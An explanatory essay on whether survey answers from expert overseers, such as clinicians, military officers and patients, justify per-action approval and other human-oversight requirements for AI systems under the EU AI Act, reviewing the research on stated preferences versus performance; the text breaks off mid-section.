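# Can the stated preferences of expert overseers be trusted as design requirements for AI oversight?

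## How a survey answer becomes an oversight requirement

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system at work and step in when something goes wrong. Legislators require it for some systems, and developers build approval prompts and stop buttons into their products to make it possible. To decide how much control overseers should have, regulators, standards bodies and developers often survey the professionals who would do the overseeing and write the majority's answer into the design. The answers are evidence, but they justify a rule only if many other assumptions also hold.

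### What an overseer does

An overseer is a professional who monitors an AI system's outputs or actions and can approve, correct or stop them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring and intervening, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, intervening often does not in itself make an overseer effective.

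Their worked example is a tool that examines CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability score. The radiologist who reads a patient's scan can override the tool for that patient. Others oversee the tool at a greater distance. A senior radiologist audits past decisions, and a clinical safety officer looks for a gradual decline in accuracy that no single scan would reveal. The three overseers need quite different controls.

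Control over single outputs or actions comes in two basic forms. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg separates human approval of an AI system's output ("human in the loop") from monitoring with the possibility of intervening ("human on the loop"). The practical difference is that if the overseer does nothing, a system that needs approval waits, while a monitored one carries on.

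The choice matters most for AI agents, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as AI systems with tools that let them act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Under per-action approval, a person must approve each consequential action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works roughly this way by default, though users can switch the prompts off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of steps. It recommends that people make decisions at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

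Many products mix the two forms. The *Singapore Consensus* describes Operator, an OpenAI agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. A survey that offers only "approval" and "no approval" as answers therefore leaves out most of what a designer could build.

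### What Article 14 requires

An oversight requirement is a binding rule or design specification that defines the human control a system must have. The most prominent example is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which are those with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and those covered by the product legislation in Annex I.

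Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must have a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, either builds the measures in or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

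- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation in place of one's own examination of the evidence;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, through a stop button or something similar.

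Article 14 does not list per-action approval and comes close to requiring it in only one case. A deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The form of control is otherwise open, so a committee can mandate approval of every action without violating the article, but it cannot cite the article as the reason.

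The AI Act is unusual among statutes in mentioning automation bias, a finding from psychology. The duty it imposes is modest, since the provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias but need not show that they resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, see difficulties in enforcing even this duty, and add that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital that allows thirty seconds per case can produce over-reliance even when the system's documentation contains many warnings.

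Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the same dates. The EU postponed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, according to the regulation's recitals on EUR-Lex.

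The delay matters for surveys because those standards are supposed to specify what the article leaves open. Whoever drafts them needs some basis for preferring one form of control to another, and practitioners' opinions are easy to collect. But the legal test, which courts will have to apply, is whether a given measure makes oversight effective, and a large majority in a survey does not show that it does.

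### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most usable account of what "effective" means. It assumes that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and concludes that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button malfunctions or the organisation routinely ignores overrides. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The overseer has to know that a risk is present and which action would avert it, but doesn't need perfect knowledge. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal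 person's attention wanders. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests due weight. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software and deliberately overturns high rankings for applicants of colour has power, knowledge and self-control, but makes the outcome worse.

On this account, someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. Organisations can easily assign that responsibility without providing these conditions, and Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight then creates an illusion of control.

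Article 14 covers these conditions unevenly. Sterz and colleagues match its powers to override and to stop with causal power and self-control, and its duties about understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the text, which deals with what people can do but not with their motives.

A survey answer also addresses only some of these conditions. A professional who asks for an approval step is asking for causal power. Her request doesn't show whether she would understand the action she was asked to approve, or whether she could still concentrate on the two-hundredth prompt of the day. It may be some evidence of her intentions, since people who ask for control presumably mean to use it for good, but they can also have other motives. Effectiveness in this sense is a matter of degree, so a control that suffices in one workplace may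 be too weak in another.

### The inference in five steps

A stated preference is what people say they want or would do when their answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is what they show they want by making choices that do have consequences. A programmer who ticks "I want to approve every action" on a questionnaire states a preference; if she later switches off the approval prompts in Claude Code to get her work done, she reveals a different one. Behaviour also needs interpreting, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions for agents, cautions that repeated approval "may reflect fatigue rather than preference".

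Suppose a hospital group wants an AI agent to handle follow-up after scans by booking appointments, ordering repeat tests, writing to patients and updating their records. The group surveys the clinicians who would oversee the agent, and most say they would want to approve each consequential action before the agent takes it. A committee must now decide whether to require this approval.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers' practices with coding agents, takes a milder version of this step by turning its findings into design advice rather than requirements. It recommends, for example, that agents let low-risk actions proceed, ask for approval of risky ones and never take certain others. It leaves to future studies whether this advice would improve approval decisions. It also lists as an untested hypothesis that previewing an action's effects leads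 to better decisions and not just more confidence. If a committee copies such advice into a specification, the advice becomes binding without the caveat that its effect on decisions is untested.

Written out, the committee's reasoning would be:

1. The clinicians say they want per-action approval.
2. If they had it, they would use it.
3. They would go on using it well.
4. Used well, it reduces harm.
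5. Therefore the hospital group should require it.

A survey supplies only the first line of the argument. Each later line needs its own evidence, and doubt about any of them lowers confidence in the whole. If the committee accepted the first line and were 80 per cent confident of each of the four later lines, given the ones above it, its confidence in the whole argument would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

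Clinicians can want the approval step and then not use it. The questionnaire took them a few minutes, but on the ward each prompt interrupts other work. They may approve a day's actions in bulk at the end of a shift, or ask for a setting that skips the prompts. They may have answered the survey honestly but imagined a less busy job.

If overseers instead answer every prompt, the log will be complete, but it will not show whether they read what they approved. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Careful checking in the first week of a trial is weak evidence that overseers will still check carefully in the sixth month. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds that governance frameworks set out what overseers must be able to do but contain little on whether they realistically can do it at each decision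 point.

Even sustained, careful checking can fail to reduce harm. Some harms come from a sequence of actions that each look reasonable. A clinician might approve four separate orders for a repeat scan, for example, and the patient would have four scans. Overseers also make mistakes. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions a week, of which 10 would harm a patient. An attentive clinician blocks 8 of the 10, but also blocks 5 per cent of the 990 sound ones, so about 50 sound actions are delayed or never happen. If a wrongful block does, on average, more than about a sixth as much damage as a harmful action, patients would be better off without the approval step. These figures are made up, but nothing in the survey rules them out. Gaube and colleagues accordingly describe the most demanding form of effective oversight as one in which people correct the erroneous outputs and leave the sound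 ones alone.

The last step differs from the others because it moves from what a control does to what an institution should require. Per-action approval might reduce harm and still be the wrong rule, if requiring approval only for irreversible actions would prevent nearly as much harm while taking a tenth of the clinicians' time. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that policy should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The company sells agents and benefits if they are interrupted less. Its evidence on how users supervise agents also comes overwhelmingly from software engineering, where, as it acknowledges, people can test and review the output before release. There is no such chance to catch errors in a letter to a patient, so the hospital committee cannot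 assume that Anthropic's conclusion applies to its own case.

The mandate could still be right even if a step in the chain fails. The committee might want a named person to answer for every order, or believe that clinicians deserve a say in how their own work is organised. These reasons for per-action approval do not depend on its preventing harm, so the committee would have to defend them on other grounds.

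## Sort the answers by what the respondents can know

Two clinicians may tick the same box on a questionnaire to say they want to approve every order, one because a person ought to answer for it and the other because they think approval will prevent harm. The first is stating a value, while the second is making a prediction that could be false. The hospital committee should sort its clinicians' answers by kind before counting them, because clinicians know much more about some of these matters than about others.

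### Four kinds of answer

Value answers concern what ought to happen, such as "a person should decide this." Nobody can correct a clinician about what she values, and a survey is a reasonable way to find out. Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, collected many such answers in a British pilot survey of 42 people, whose two largest groups were patients and health professionals. One respondent wrote that AI can back up a professional's choice of treatment "but must not dictate". Another, who has a chronic illness, wanted a part in treatment decisions even if a model could calculate which option was likely to work best. Medical training gives a doctor no greater say than this patient on such a question, and a committee that surveys only clinicians learns only one party's values.

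Reports of experience, such as "the alerts arrive too late", describe what has happened to the respondent, so the expert has the advantage of having been there. A dermatologist told Smith and Ives that much of the AI in the specialty was "not fit for skin of colour", a fault that a designer without clinical experience might never have thought to ask about. Such reports can still be wrong in detail. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) analysed raw data from 73 studies of people using software and found that users' perceptions of a phenomenon generally did not correlate with objective measurements of it. If clinicians complain of late alerts, the committee should believe that something is wrong with the alerts, then check the timestamps to see whether lateness is the problem.

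Forecasts of one's own behaviour ("I would read every prompt") are weaker evidence. The clinician knows her own intentions better than any surveyor, but whether she acts on them also depends on conditions she may never have worked under, such as a short-staffed night with two hundred prompts. A log of how she and her colleagues handled similar prompts would be a better guide.

She has the least authority on causal claims, such as "approval prevents harm". To test that claim, she would have to compare patients treated with and without approval, and she usually sees only one arrangement at a time. She also remembers the errors she catches but doesn't know how many she misses. If she catches three of the agent's errors in a month, her detection rate, the share of faulty actions she catches, could be 75 per cent or 9 per cent, depending on whether she missed one or thirty. Years of this can make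 her more confident in approval without making her a better judge of it. Her training does qualify her to tell the committee which wrong orders would hurt a patient and how badly.

Answers often mix these kinds. A clinician who says "I want to approve every order" may be expressing a principle, a bad memory of last month's bookings and a belief about error rates. The committee can separate much of this by asking whether she would still want the approval step if a trial showed that it caught no errors. If she says yes, she values approval itself, and the committee can weigh that against other people's values. If she says no, she is claiming that approval catches errors, which a trial could refute. The question is hypothetical, so the committee should treat her answer only as a guide to what she meant.

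### What American doctors ranked first

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body that also lobbies on AI policy, surveyed US doctors in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The AMA's (2025) summary of its November 2024 survey of 1,183 practising physicians reports that 47 per cent ranked "increased oversight" first among five regulatory actions. This option meant more oversight of AI-enabled medical devices "by governing bodies such as the FDA", the US regulator of drugs and devices. None of the five options would have given a doctor control over an AI system's output, so the 47 per cent figure shows a wish for stricter government supervision of devices and does not support an approval step. Henry (2025) also points out, in *How to ease physician concerns about health AI* on the AMA's own news service, that most doctors ranked something else first.

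The wording also limits the result, because the AMA asked which actions would increase trust in AI and make the respondent more likely to adopt it. The answers are therefore largely doctors' forecasts of their own willingness to use AI, and an action can raise that willingness without making patients any safer.

By early 2026, doctors' top priority for regulation had changed to clear liability frameworks, meaning rules on who bears legal responsibility when AI causes harm. This option received 31 per cent of first-place rankings in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), where 1,419 of the 1,692 participants answered the question about regulation. The table compares average ranks, where a lower number means a higher priority. The 2024 averages are calculated from the share of doctors who gave each option each rank.

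| Regulatory action | Average rank among 5 options, 2024 | Average rank among 7 options, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear liability frameworks | not offered | 3.0 |
| Surveillance of tools after they reach the market | not offered | 3.4 |
| More oversight of AI-enabled medical devices | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| More oversight of AI tools that are not devices | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Rules on insurers' use of AI to judge medical necessity | 3.4 | 4.4 |
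| Rules on patient consent | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Rules on telling patients about AI use | 3.1 | 4.8 |

The two options that American doctors now rank highest were not on the 2024 list, so their lead doesn't show that doctors changed their minds in 14 months. Among the five older options, oversight of devices came first both times and oversight of other tools came second. The only real change in their order is that telling patients about AI use fell from third place to last. Doctors already cared about liability in 2024, when more than 80 per cent said in answer to a separate question that it was important that they not be held liable for the errors of AI models, but the ranking question gave them no way to show it.

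A lasting rule should not be based on whichever option ranked first, because that depends on what else was on the list. An average also hides disagreement. In 2024, 18 per cent of doctors ranked the rules on insurers first and 41 per cent ranked them last, so a committee that read only the average would think doctors were lukewarm about the rules rather than divided.

Opinions can also become outdated. The EU's oversight duties for Annex III systems start to apply in December 2027, three years after the 2024 wave, and many more doctors have gained first-hand experience of the tools since that wave. The share who named at least one AI application in their own practice rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 48 per cent in 2024 and 72 per cent in 2026. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), a press release, gives the latest figure as 81 per cent, but that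 includes the 9 per cent who were uncertain which AI applications their practice offered. Even reports of experience are reliable only if respondents know that the tools they are using are AI.

Doctors' views on how involved they would ideally like to be in the adoption of AI tools in their practice hardly changed. The share who wanted to be either consulted or responsible was 86 per cent in 2023, 83 per cent in 2024 and 85 per cent in 2026, when 55 per cent wanted consultation and 30 per cent wanted responsibility. Differences of two or three points mean little because only the 2026 wave included partial responses. Doctors are the right people to ask because the question concerns their own working lives. Their reported experience also supports the wish, since 65 per cent said in 2024 that they had no direct influence on technology decisions where they worked. These answers make a good case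 that the hospital group should consult its clinicians before it buys the follow-up agent. They give no reason to make clinicians approve each order once the agent is running, because the AMA did not ask about that.

### Answers from people who had tried the job

The AMA's respondents answered about AI in general. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people an oversight task before asking what they wanted. The participants, aged 20 to 32, had all graded students' work in psychology or computer science but had almost no experience of using AI to do it. Working in groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check the points an AI system had awarded to students' answers in two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

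Most participants started by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. One blamed the layout, saying, "I reverted to old habits of grading exams." All four groups realized that checking everything was neither achievable nor efficient. In a later session, each group designed its ideal interface on paper. All four sorted or filtered the tests so that an overseer could concentrate on the important ones, and two deliberately left out an accept-or-reject decision for each test. If the researchers had only sent out a questionnaire beforehand, they might well have found that most participants wanted to check every test, since that is what most of them first tried to do.

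From the discussions Faas and colleagues drew four requirements. Overseers wanted:

- a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks;
- insight into what the AI can do and how it reaches its decisions;
- a way to contribute something meaningful;
- exchange with other overseers and with the AI.

These requirements deserve weight because they come from experience. Participants felt frustrated, bored or useless within 20 minutes, and an overseer who feels that way every day may stop trying. Twelve people are enough to reveal such a problem, though far too few to show how common it is.

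Some features that participants proposed depend on causal claims that the workshops did not test. All four groups wanted to concentrate on unusual cases, such as tests with zero or full points, because they expected the AI to do worse there. If the AI's errors were concentrated among middling scores, this focus would steer overseers away from them. One group wanted a penguin on the screen that danced or smiled at good answers. That might make the work more pleasant, but Faas and colleagues caution that an overseer's relationship with the AI may also affect how well she oversees it. They offer their design advice as points for reflection rather than prescriptions, and a standards body that borrows from the study should treat it the same way.

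Health workers in rural Kenya had much longer to form a view. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AIFYA, a tablet-based system that recommends care for newborns, over ten months of routine use. Clinicians had to acknowledge, modify or reject each recommendation before proceeding, which is close to per-action approval. None of the 33 workers who answered the survey at the end had used AI or decision-support tools before the project, and 26 of them (79 per cent) rated human oversight very or extremely important. Seventeen named over-dependence on the technology as their main concern, and 10 named the accuracy of its recommendations.

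With only 33 respondents, the true share of such workers who rate oversight this highly could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 89 per cent, even if the sample were random. The larger problem is that respondents who call oversight "important" could be expressing a value or making a causal claim, and their ratings don't show which.

The worry about over-dependence is easier to classify because it is a forecast that clinicians will lean on the system, which is how an approval step fails. Kuria and colleagues interpret the workers' concerns as "reinforcing the importance of maintaining a mandatory human-in-the-loop framework", but the same concerns could equally suggest that mandatory review is not enough. Specialists who reviewed the system's advice in 118 selected scenarios judged it incorrect in 12, a category that includes potentially unsafe advice. The evaluation did not cover which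 recommendations clinicians followed, so we don't know whether they rejected advice of that sort. AIFYA logs every override automatically, so a follow-up study could find out.

### Do people prefer what works best for them?

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, have compared users' preferences with their performance for decades, and their results give a rough idea of how far to trust a request for a particular control. Nielsen and Levy (1994) collected published comparisons of user interfaces and found a correlation of 0.44 between preference and measured performance, which means that preference accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in performance. According to Hornbæk and Law, they drew on 57 studies, and in about three-quarters of cases users preferred the interface with which they performed better. On that evidence, a committee that knew nothing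 else would do well to follow users' preferences, though it would still choose the worse design about one time in four.

Hornbæk and Law found a much weaker link in their own data. Satisfaction correlated at 0.164 with effectiveness (measures such as error rates) and at 0.196 with efficiency (measures such as time). These correlations account for about 3 and 4 per cent of the variation, respectively.

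The two analyses answer somewhat different questions. Nielsen and Levy asked whether the design that users liked better also served them better, which is close to the committee's problem. Hornbæk and Law calculated correlations at the most detailed level the data allowed, usually that of individual users, so their low figures mean that a user's satisfaction is a poor guide to that user's performance. However, Nielsen and Levy had to rely on published summaries that often lacked statistical detail, and Hornbæk and Law obtained usable data from only 73 of 386 eligible studies. Hornbæk and Law also excluded interfaces for driving and flying, which are among those most similar to AI oversight.

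In both analyses, the users had worked with the designs they judged. Clinicians who only imagine an approval step have not, so their preferences probably predict performance less well. Even ratings based on use need careful interpretation. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective* (2000) separates ratings given during work from those given afterwards, and warns that the later ones may reflect a lasting impression of the system without predicting performance well. Kissel (1995), in *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, found that how closely ratings match performance depends partly on the user's experience with computers. A pilot should therefore record what overseers think both during and after a shift, and separate newcomers' answers from those of experienced users.

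In a 1995 article, *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them*, Andre and Wickens drew attention to cases where preference misleads, and later research identified a recurring pattern among them. Users and designers alike prefer highly realistic displays despite performing poorly with them. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) proposes that this preference comes from familiarity and from overconfidence in one's own powers of observation. In an earlier experiment by Smallman and St. John, participants greatly underestimated both how hard it was to spot changes on a display and how much a tool built for that purpose would help.

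Overseers of AI could easily make the same mistake. A clinician who overrates her ability to notice a wrong order will ask to see every order and undervalue software that flags the suspicious ones. Letting each overseer configure her own screen would not solve this. Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012) note in *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays* that such flexibility helps only if users know how to fit the display to the task, and that people may want more complexity and realism than is best for them.

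Designers can take a preference seriously without acting on it. A post on the British government's user research blog, *Why we care more about effectiveness than efficiency or satisfaction* (2017), explains why forms on the GOV.UK website do not move the cursor to the next box automatically. Some people grumble about this in usability tests, but they quickly fill in the form and move on. The team knew of no way to build the feature that worked for everyone, and it gave priority to the few people the feature might stop from using the service at all. In the hospital, patients could lose the most from a popular control, and they did not answer the survey.

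### What experts know but cannot put into words

The committee should still consider clinicians' views about what prevents harm, because much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can act on it but cannot easily explain it. An experienced nurse may pick out the newborn who is getting worse and be unable to name the sign she noticed. If she is asked why she wants to see every order, she may give a poor reason even though the request is a good one.

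Habit can feel much the same to the person who has it. The participant who went back to grading exams the old way was also drawing on years of practice, but that practice got in the way of the new job. More questionnaires will not reliably tell the two apart. Watching people work is more likely to. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues did this when designing a prototype decision aid for US Navy tactical officers. They tested experienced decision makers in demanding scenarios and found that existing systems served them badly and that they periodically lost situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on around them. The team then built displays around an analysis of the decisions officers face and studied the prototype with eight expert officers.

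The hospital committee could do something similar on a small scale. An observer could sit with clinicians as they handle ordinary follow-up orders, note which ones make them pause, and immediately ask what caught their attention. If the clinicians let routine bookings through but kept stopping at repeat scans for patients with kidney disease, the committee could try an approval step for those scans. It would be relying on the clinicians' judgement during real work to choose where to test the step, rather than on their questionnaire answers.

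## Check how the question was asked

A committee that cannot watch people at work usually has to rely on a survey, often one that someone else designed. The same clinicians can seem to want strict control or very little, depending on what the questionnaire describes and which answers it offers. Most surveys about AI oversight use a rating scale, a vignette or a conjoint experiment, and these methods support different conclusions.

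### Rating scales

On a rating scale, respondents pick a number for how much they trust, want or agree with something, and researchers compare the averages. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing tasks to AI agents, average trust was lower for AI agents alone (3.02) than for human workers (3.41) or teams of humans and AI (3.43). These ratings don't show how much delay respondents would accept to have a person involved, because they could give a high rating without giving anything up.

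Ratings also depend heavily on the question's wording. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports on surveys of students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks, provided people stayed involved in the decisions. Here, involvement meant "human on the loop" monitoring, so the result is not evidence that the officers favour per-action approval.

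Researchers can lose the same distinction when they analyze the answers. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave public survey, offered both "AI decision with human oversight" and "AI-assisted human decision" as answers. The main analysis merged them because they were "conceptually very similar". They are very different to a designer, because the AI decides in the first and a person decides in the second. In the unmerged results, far fewer people chose "AI decision with human oversight" in the second wave in every scenario except hiring, while support for "AI-assisted human decision" was steadier.

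Specific questions tend to produce more usable answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with what they rewarded. On average, people's general priorities had almost no relation to how much they rewarded the text features that researchers had chosen to represent those priorities, but their requests about length did match the weight they gave to length. A hospital should therefore ask about a particular approval step rather than about "oversight".

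### Vignettes, and officers who support AI they do not trust

A vignette is a short description of a hypothetical case for respondents to judge. If researchers write several versions and assign them at random, differences in the average answers show the effect of whatever they changed.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, describes an experiment of this kind that he ran in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include the country's future generals and admirals. Four groups of officers each read about an AI-enhanced technology used for either tactical or strategic decisions, with either human or machine oversight. A fifth, baseline group read a description that left out both details. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

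For strategic decisions, trust was 18.8 per cent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower under human oversight than among officers who read nothing about oversight. Human oversight therefore seems to have limited the loss of trust without preventing it. The officers who read nothing about oversight presumably imagined something they found more acceptable, such as a familiar battlefield tool.

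Of the four uses, officers most supported tactical decisions under machine oversight, but they trusted this use significantly less than they supported it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their own preferences.

An oversight requirement should not simply follow either answer. Trust here means the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected, so an officer who gives a low rating is predicting failure, which engineers can test. Support is a judgement about adoption, and an officer may accept some failures in exchange for speed. A procurement board that read only the support ratings could conclude that officers saw no need for human supervision, when they may only have thought the risk worth taking. The board would do better to use the support ratings to decide whether to adopt the system, and the trust ratings to decide where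 to look for faults and place checks. Neither rating identifies the right check, because Lushenko did not ask the officers to choose one.

### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Respondents usually see two options side by side, each a random combination of features, and choose one. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. The usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much changing one feature changes the chance that respondents choose an option, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

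Suppose 25 clinicians each compare eight pairs of follow-up agents. The agents differ in whether a clinician must approve each order and in how many harmful orders they propose per 1,000. That makes 200 choices between 400 displayed agents. The results, which are invented, might be:

| Approval of each order | Harmful orders per 1,000 | Times shown | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 100 | 70 |
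| Yes | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| No | 2 | 100 | 60 |
| No | 10 | 100 | 20 |

Clinicians chose agents with approval 120 times out of 200 (0.60) and agents without it 80 times out of 200 (0.40). The AMCE of approval is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The same calculation for the lower rate of harmful orders gives 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

Approval adds 0.10 to the chance that clinicians choose the more accurate agent and 0.30 to the chance that they choose the less accurate one, which averages to an AMCE of 0.20. If the hospital is about to buy the more accurate agent, that average overstates how much approval matters to its clinicians.

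A positive AMCE also does not mean that most people want the feature. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, explain that it combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. Suppose that 40 of 100 clinicians care deeply about approval, and it raises their chance of choosing an agent by 0.50. The other 60 would mildly prefer to do without it, and it lowers their chance by 0.10. The AMCE is 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.14, although a majority is against approval.

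### What the war college officers rated

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment that Lushenko ran at the same two colleges, also in October 2023. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports nearly 100 high-quality responses, which yielded more than 800 ratings. It was a convenience sample, so it does not represent the US military as a whole.

The officers imagined a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. Each officer read nine randomly generated descriptions of the technology, one at a time, and rated his or her trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied nine attributes:

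- the platform (ground, air or space);
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection;
- precision;
- autonomy (manual, mixed or full);
- civilian deaths;
- friendly soldiers saved;
- contribution to the mission;
- regulation (none, US or international);
- which other country had adopted the technology.

Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so his AMCEs measure changes in average trust, not in the chance of choosing an option. Full autonomy lowered the officers' trust by 0.09 compared with mixed control, in which people keep some control. That is a little over a third of a point on the original scale. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 and international regulation raised it by 0.09. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered it by 0.31, more than three times the effect of full autonomy.

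They did not want as much control as possible either. They trusted manual operation less than mixed control, and even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, above the midpoint of the scale. A defence ministry could cite the experiment as evidence against removing people altogether, but not for making a person approve every action, because that was not one of the attributes.

The wording is also a problem because Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions in the war room, but the officers read about a technology that army forces use in war. He argues that attitudes probably carry over across levels of decision, and invites scholars who disagree to repeat the survey with strategic scenarios. But trust varied with the level of decision in his own vignette experiment, which gives some reason to doubt his argument. Until someone repeats the survey, it is safer to read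 it as measuring trust in battlefield systems.

Lushenko checked whether officers were paying attention by showing them one description twice, before and after the main task. Their two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. He also treated a completion time of one to ten minutes as a sign of attention, which allows at most about a minute per description. He acknowledges that some of the random combinations were unrealistic and that the survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis.

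Answers also depend on who is asked. Nearly 500 officer cadets took the survey a month later. They trusted the technology more than their future commanders did and were more willing to work with less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed most to the mission. If junior staff will oversee the AI, senior staff's answers are a poor substitute for theirs.

### Patients who weighed a clinician against performance

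None of Lushenko's attributes compared the AI's skill with a person's. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, made that comparison in a conjoint experiment with 3,000 US adults. The respondents imagined having a rash that an AI model would diagnose from a photograph. Each compared six pairs of visits that differed in the AI's performance, its training data, its approvals and whether a clinician was present. They answered as patients, not overseers, so the results cannot show how much control clinicians want.

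| Feature of the visit | Compared with | AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 0.325 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 0.248 |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 0.191 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 0.184 |
| Approval by the FDA | No FDA approval | 0.111 |
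| Certification by the local hospital | No local certification | 0.078 |

Stated performance can therefore outweigh a clinician's presence, but the comparison depends on the range of performance tested. The effect of 0.325 is for going from an AI worse than a general practitioner to one better than a specialist. Going from general practitioner level to better than a specialist adds only 0.325 − 0.191 = 0.134, which is less than the 0.184 for a clinician's presence. If every AI in the experiment had been at least as good as a general practitioner, the clinician's presence might well have had the larger effect.

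Respondents may also have wanted the clinician for reasons unrelated to oversight. Bracic and colleagues use the clinician's presence to represent a human in the loop, but the visit descriptions marked "Clinician present during the visit" only "yes" or "no". A patient might want a clinician there for reassurance or to answer questions about treatment.

Respondents give an AI system's performance so much weight when researchers state it that answers to a vignette omitting it are hard to interpret. One clinician may picture an agent that invents drug doses, and another a dependable booking system. If both ask for an approval step, their answers apply to different systems. The vignette's wording can also influence what they picture. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, show that people who learn one fact about a scenario revise their beliefs about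 others. Describing a country as "a democracy", for example, changes where respondents think it is. Mentioning an approval step may similarly suggest to clinicians that the agent makes many mistakes.

### Testing whether people want a person for the errors

A conjoint experiment that varies the error rate can help separate values from causal claims. If people want human control because it catches mistakes, they should want it more when mistakes are more common. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,919 US job seekers, who chose between AI hiring systems that wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The systems also varied in who made the decision and in safeguards such as an appeal to a human reviewer.

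Involving a person in the decision raised the chance of choosing a system by 0.272. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent raised it by 0.285. The gap between these two effects was too small to distinguish from chance. But the effect of human involvement did not grow with the error rate. It was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent, 0.289 at 20 per cent and 0.239 at 30 per cent.

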